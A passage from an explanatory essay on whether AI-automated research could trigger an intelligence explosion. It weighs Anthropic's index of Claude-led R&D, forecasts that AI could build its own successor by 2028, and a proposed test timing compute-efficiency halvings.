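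In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. These results are compatible. If the index measured working time and Claude finished its share instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the index.

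Naam reads OpenAI's records as showing that AI systems progressed slowly on real research tasks from June to October 2026, which likewise gives no sign of an explosion so far. Others expect one of its preconditions soon. In a September 2026 paper, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had already estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI could build its own successor without human involvement.

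Even if Clark is right, an explosion need not follow. A machine could design its successor without human help, but each improvement could still be harder than the last. Automation would remove the human bottleneck, but *r* could remain below 1.

### A test without a scale of intelligence

Like Chalmers's argument from a self-amplifying capacity, these models don't require a single measure of intelligence. Researchers can instead measure how much computing power a system needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed set of tasks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this approach. Halving the computing power needed is a twofold improvement on a ratio scale, however intelligence is defined.

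A test for explosive feedback would keep the number of human researchers and chips constant and record how long each halving takes. If the halvings come at ever shorter intervals as AI does more of the research, the feedback is outweighing the growing difficulty, and if the intervals lengthen, it is not. The result could differ between fields such as programming and drug design, so a positive result in one would not show that every ability was exploding.

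In practice, companies keep hiring people and buying chips. World Commerce Review, citing Epoch AI, reports that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so faster progress could come from the added chips instead of the feedback. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects an explosion could blame slow progress on the last few tasks that still need people, while a skeptic could attribute fast progress to one-time gains from automating easy tasks.
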